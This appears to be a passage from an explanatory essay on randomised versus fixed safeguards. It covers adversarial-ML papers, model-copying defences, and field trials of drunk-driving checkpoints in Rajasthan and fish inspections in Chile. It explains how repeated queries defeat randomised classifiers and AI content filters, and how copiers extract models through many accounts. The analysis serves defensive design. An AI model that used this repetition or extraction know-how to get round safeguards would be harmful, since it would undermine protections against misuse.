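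This guarantee doesn't last, because after ten attempts the attacker's probability of having succeeded is 0.9999. It helps the defender much more if a failed attempt can end the attacks. Suppose each failure has an even chance of being the attacker's last, because the police arrest him or he gives up. If he otherwise keeps trying, he eventually succeeds with probability 0.75 when the defender redraws the placement, and 0.775 when the defender keeps one placement and he switches routes. The two policies now differ little, and both are far better for the defender than when the attacker can keep trying after every failure and is nearly certain to succeed.

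Redrawing helps more when every success does further harm, because an attacker who finds an open route can keep using it until the defender redraws. An attacker who switches routes until he finds an open one and then stays on it succeeds in an average of 99.5 out of 100 attempts if the placement never changes, and 60 if the defender redraws before each attempt.

### Classifiers that answer at random

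Machine learning researchers have had a similar argument about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, such as photographs by what they show. An attacker can sometimes make a classifier get a picture wrong by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. A fixed classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, while a randomised one makes a new random draw for each query, so its answer can vary.

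In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat the contest as a zero-sum game. They show that if the attacker is penalized at least slightly for altering a picture, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side always wants to change its choice, as in the two-road game. They also prove that for every fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better against the worst attack. Both sides have infinitely many choices, so the usual minimax theorems don't apply, and the proof doesn't identify the best mixture.

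They tested a mixture of classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 55 per cent of the pictures correctly under one strong attack and 53 per cent under another. A fixed classifier whose training included altered pictures, the usual defence, labelled 42 and 35 per cent correctly.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, reached the opposite conclusion by letting the attacker ask again. They call the problem the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Let p be the probability that the randomised classifier labels an altered picture correctly. Let q be the same probability for a fixed version that makes one random draw and uses it for every query. After N queries with the same picture, they argue,

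p^N ≤ q.

The left side is the probability that the randomised classifier is right every time. The fixed version's answer never changes, so more queries don't affect the right side. Since p and q are equal on average, repetition can only favour the fixed version. With p = 0.9, the randomised classifier answers all ten of ten queries correctly only 35 per cent of the time. In the last two rows of the table, p is the chance that a safeguard stops an attempt, which is 0.4. After three attempts, the left side is 0.064 and the right side is 0.4.

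The inequality holds on average but not for every picture. The fixed version is either always right or always wrong about a given picture, so q is 1 or 0 for that picture. If q averages 0.9, the fixed version is wrong about one picture in ten, however often the attacker queries it. With one of those pictures, the randomised version still has a 35 per cent chance of being right ten times in a row.

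The comparison also depends on the attacker submitting the same picture every time, with little effort and no risk. Lucas and colleagues state this assumption, but it doesn't appear in the formula. Fixing the draw protects against an attacker who repeats one picture, but not against one who switches pictures. If he tries ten different pictures, and the fixed classifier is wrong about each with an independent probability of 0.1, he finds a mistake with probability 0.65, the same as if he sent one picture ten times to the randomised version.

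Their experiments on repeated attempts used randomised smoothing, in which a classifier adds random noise to several copies of a picture, labels each copy and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who kept querying the classifier, the randomised version did worse than the fixed one for every number of copies they tried, including the 100 used by the method's inventors. The difference shrinks as the number of copies grows, because the vote then varies less from one query to the next.

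Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against strong attacks that don't rely on repetition. For smoothing, the random and fixed versions did equally well once the vote included about five copies, and a second defence gave nearly identical results with and without fresh noise. A third defence adds noise to a picture and then uses another program to clean it. It labelled 88 per cent of pictures correctly with fresh noise each time but only 67 per cent with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83 per cent, and cycling through three did as well as fresh noise.

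They conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, which isn't random. But in the same figures, a fixed defence loses 21 percentage points and a small rotation recovers them. The 88 per cent may be too high, since randomness can disrupt a standard attack without removing the weakness that a better one would find. Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone proposing a randomised defence also test a fixed version. With smoothing, though, the method's mathematical guarantee no longer holds once the noise is fixed.

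The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Pinot and colleagues count only one answer per picture. If their mixture had the same 55 per cent chance of classifying every picture correctly, a second query would lower its score to 30 per cent, below the fixed classifier's 42 per cent. The actual drop would be smaller because the chance varies between pictures.

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a later defence that follows the same reasoning about repetition as Lucas and colleagues. It is meant to stop people from copying a classifier by sending it many inputs and training their own model on the answers. For each input, the classifier returns a probability for every class. The defence distorts the probabilities of the less likely classes, which are useful to a copier, but leaves the most likely class unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of a copy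 from 81 to 52 per cent without reducing the accuracy of the original classifier.

If the distortion changed independently with every query, a copier could send the same input many times and average the answers. Averaging 100 answers would reduce the noise to a tenth. Ullah and Khojasteh therefore make the distortion depend only on the input. They also offer a version that randomly selects some inputs and distorts them more heavily, even if that changes the most likely class. The random selection is made once for each input and kept, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

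The copier can still switch to using only the most likely class and ignoring the probabilities. The resulting copy is 82 per cent accurate, as good as without the defence. A separate distortion for each user would be a poor substitute for one that depends on the input, because a copier can open many accounts. Ullah and Khojasteh cite an Anthropic report of a copying campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

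The same arithmetic applies to any AI model safeguard that depends partly on chance. Suppose a filter has an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous request each time it is sent. Someone who sends the request 100 times then has a 63 per cent chance of getting it through at least once. The filter should instead give the same answer to the same request, and as far as possible to close variants of it.

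Repetition works against the attacker when one detection is enough to stop him. In the earlier example of human review, staff chose flagged conversations at random, and each had about a 4 per cent chance of review. A user who starts 100 flagged conversations has a 98 per cent chance that staff will read at least one. Making a new random choice each time is useful for this kind of safeguard, provided staff can act on what they find before the harm occurs.

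### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

These calculations take as given how quickly people learn where safeguards are, but field trials can show it. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where the police had hardly ever run them before.

Each police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers in the area. The researchers then assigned 75 stations at random to a fixed plan, with every checkpoint at the best place on the same day of the week. Another 72 stations rotated their checkpoints among the three places on random days, and 76 stations ran no campaign. The campaigns ran for one to three months in the autumns of 2010 and 2011. Stations held one to three checkpoints a week, from 7 to 10 p.m.

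The best-known result is that night accidents fell by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues credit this to rotating checkpoints in their abstract, but in their results the same figures are the average for all stations with fixed or rotating checkpoints. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, also reports them as the combined effect in its summary, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. The table shows the latest estimates for each plan separately.

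| Stations | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating checkpoints | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed checkpoints | −8%, not significant | −22%, not significant |

The rows for the separate plans apply only to stations that used their own officers. Nearly half of the stations used teams from a reserve force, and the estimated reductions there were smaller. Including those stations lowers both figures for rotating checkpoints to about 30 per cent, close to the 29 and 30 per cent that J-PAL reports.

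The evidence is stronger for accidents than for deaths. If rotating checkpoints had no effect on accidents, a fall of 35 per cent or more would occur by chance less than three times in a thousand. The corresponding figure for deaths is just under eight in a hundred. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is also statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Fixed checkpoints may still save lives, but any effect was too small or too variable for the trial to detect.

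Two other details call for some caution. The police carried out only 63 per cent of the scheduled checkpoints for which the researchers have records, so the results describe the campaign as the police ran it, not as it was planned. The researchers also registered the trial only in August 2017, almost six years after the campaigns, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2017). Registering a trial before it starts makes it harder to choose the most favourable outcomes afterwards.

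The arrest figures suggest that drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. At stations with a fixed plan, each additional weekly checkpoint reduced drunk-driving arrests by about 0.5 per night, from an average of a little over one. At rotating stations, more frequent checks did not reduce arrests. The difference between the two groups also grew over the weeks.

Drivers had other ways to adapt. Daytime accidents rose where checkpoints rotated, perhaps because some people drank and drove earlier in the day. The increase could be due to chance, but if real, it cancels nearly half of the reduction in night accidents. Drivers also learned that the campaign had ended. J-PAL reports that the campaign's effect disappeared about 91 days after the last checkpoint.

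Some drivers in the areas of fixed stations were more cautious than they needed to be. After the campaign, the police held one checkpoint in every area at the second-best place, which the fixed stations had never used. At these checkpoints, they caught 63 per cent fewer drunk drivers in the areas of rotating stations than in areas without a campaign, and 32 per cent fewer in the areas of fixed stations, although the second estimate is imprecise. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who saw a checkpoint on the main road assumed there would be others elsewhere. A fixed placement can protect places it doesn't cover as long as people don't know it is fixed.

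Banerjee and colleagues explored other plans with a model in which drivers update their beliefs each time they meet, or fail to meet, a checkpoint. Given the beliefs drivers seem to have had in 2010 and 2011, the best use of 20 checkpoints is to spread them over 100 days, with 40 per cent on the main road and 30 per cent on each of the other roads. The model predicts that this would reduce drunk driving by 67 per cent, or by 72 per cent if the police announce the start of the campaign.

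The best plan is very different if drivers know from long experience how the police operate. It lasts only 20 days, puts 90 per cent of the checkpoints on the main road, and cuts drunk driving by 97 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent of checkpoints go on the side roads, because drivers would otherwise know that those roads were safe. With a small chance of a checkpoint there too, meeting the police on the main road is enough to deter people from driving drunk on any of the three roads.

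This is a random placement with very unequal probabilities, and it works because drivers in the model would lose far more from meeting the police than they gain from driving drunk. The estimate of that loss is very uncertain, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate, and nobody has tested the plan on real roads. Still, the result shows why equal rotation isn't always best. When people would lose a lot from being detected even once, a low probability of detection is enough to deter them, so the defender can put most safeguards where they are most useful.

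### Fish inspections in Chile

The people in a second trial had more to gain from breaking the rules. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, each September while it breeds. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a trial, run with the national fisheries service, that varied inspections of street markets in September 2015. A seller caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

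The same sellers travel together between markets on different days of the week, in what the researchers call a circuit. Of 106 circuits, inspectors visited 39 on a predictable schedule, 44 on varying days and 23 not at all. Some of the inspected circuits had one visit a week and others had more. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake.

Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 points for predictable ones. The 6-point reduction could be due to chance, but the difference between the two schedules is statistically significant. Sellers inspected at one market tended to sell more on days when they worked at another. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between schedules, which were randomly assigned, because inspectors chose which markets to visit within each circuit.

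Surprisingly, sales fell by 16 points with one visit a week but by only 7 with more frequent visits. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that frequent visits taught sellers how to avoid fines. But a difference this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time if frequency had no effect, so the trial doesn't establish that frequent visits work less well.

The sellers' behaviour is stronger evidence of learning. Some hid their hake, and others put it on ice and said they had caught it legally in August. Inspectors were more lenient about frozen fish, although many sellers admitted to the shoppers that their fish was actually fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected circuits used one of these methods. After a fourth visit, almost all of them did. In markets far from any inspections, the shoppers found no hidden or frozen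 hake once the campaign had begun.

Sellers were learning both when and where inspectors would come and how to get through an inspection. An unpredictable schedule makes the time and place harder to learn, but sellers can learn how to get through an inspection from every visit, even an unexpected one. Suppose more visits raise a seller's daily chance of an inspection from 0.3 to 0.5, but the extra experience lets him escape half of the fines. His daily chance of a fine then falls from 0.3 to 0.25. Redrawing the placement doesn't stop sellers from learning how to get through inspections, so the inspectors would need to change what they look for.

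Sellers also seem to have learned from each other. About 4 per cent of those in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected circuit hid or froze their hake, compared with none further away. Banerjee and colleagues also looked for signs that drivers in Rajasthan told each other about checkpoints. If word spread, they expected arrests to drop sharply in the days after a checkpoint, but they found no such drop.

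The researchers also tested a campaign that asked shoppers not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales by 13 points, about as much as inspections did overall, and sellers did not respond by hiding or freezing fish. The campaign worked by lowering demand, so sellers had no schedule to learn or inspector to deceive.

### Patrols without a comparison group

Security agencies have used random schedules for years. Kim and colleagues report that organisations including the US Federal Air Marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have planned patrols with security games, and they put the savings for the US government at over $100 million.

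These examples show that large organisations can compute random schedules, staff them and follow them in daily work. The savings suggest that the agencies also found the schedules economical. But Kim and colleagues do not compare the patrols with similar sites that kept their old schedules, so the examples don't show whether randomising prevented any attacks.

When attacks are rare, a period without any is weak evidence that patrols work. An airport that would average one attack every 50 years without patrols has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without an attack. Patrols that prevented half of all attacks would raise that chance only to 90 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,400 airport-years with random patrols, and as many without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a reduction. Even if they found one, attackers might have gone to other targets, as the drivers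 in Rajasthan went to other roads.

An agency can test its patrols without waiting for an attack. It can check whether an observer who has watched them for a month can predict the next day's schedule, and it can send people to try to get past them. These tests measure how predictable and how effective the patrols are, but not how many attackers they deter.

### Drivers, fish sellers and determined attackers

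Both trials support the idea that people learn to avoid a predictable safeguard when they have time and an alternative. Someone planning a serious attack has more reason than a drunk driver to study the defences, so a fixed placement that the attacker can observe should work no better against him than against drunk drivers.

The size of the effects is much harder to carry over. The checkpoints in Rajasthan caught fewer than two drunk drivers a night on average, and drivers could get their vehicles back in as little as a day. Accidents fell mainly because other people chose not to drive drunk, or not to drive at all. In the table at the start of this section, nobody is deterred, so a safeguard helps only by stopping the attempts that reach it. A fine of about $50 was enough to change many drivers' plans, but it's unclear how many people willing to cause mass harm the risk of prison would deter.

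The average can also hide the people who matter most. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, a typical driver gets slightly less out of driving drunk than out of staying at home, so a small risk is enough to deter them. In Chile, at most of the stalls still selling hake at the end of the month, sellers had learned to hide it or pass it off as frozen. Inspections reduced the number of offenders, but those who remained were better at evading inspection. That is still a clear gain if each sale does a little damage, but much less reassuring if a single remaining offender could cause a catastrophe.

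Rare attackers also learn under different conditions from the drivers and fish sellers, who went out week after week and met the police or the inspectors several times. Someone who places a single order for dangerous DNA has no such history to learn from, and a failed order may bring the police. The placement of safeguards at that step can therefore stay hidden for longer. An attacker using a chatbot can learn faster than the fish sellers did, because he can send hundreds of requests in a day and read about other people's attempts.

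The companies that are supposed to guard the attack routes may be the closest match to the fish sellers. A DNA supplier that skips its checks to save money makes that choice with every order, has a business to lose and can learn when auditors usually come. The results from Chile are good evidence for auditing such companies on unpredictable dates. They also suggest that auditors should vary their methods, for instance by placing test orders that look ordinary, because a company can learn to pass a familiar inspection while skipping its checks the rest of the year.
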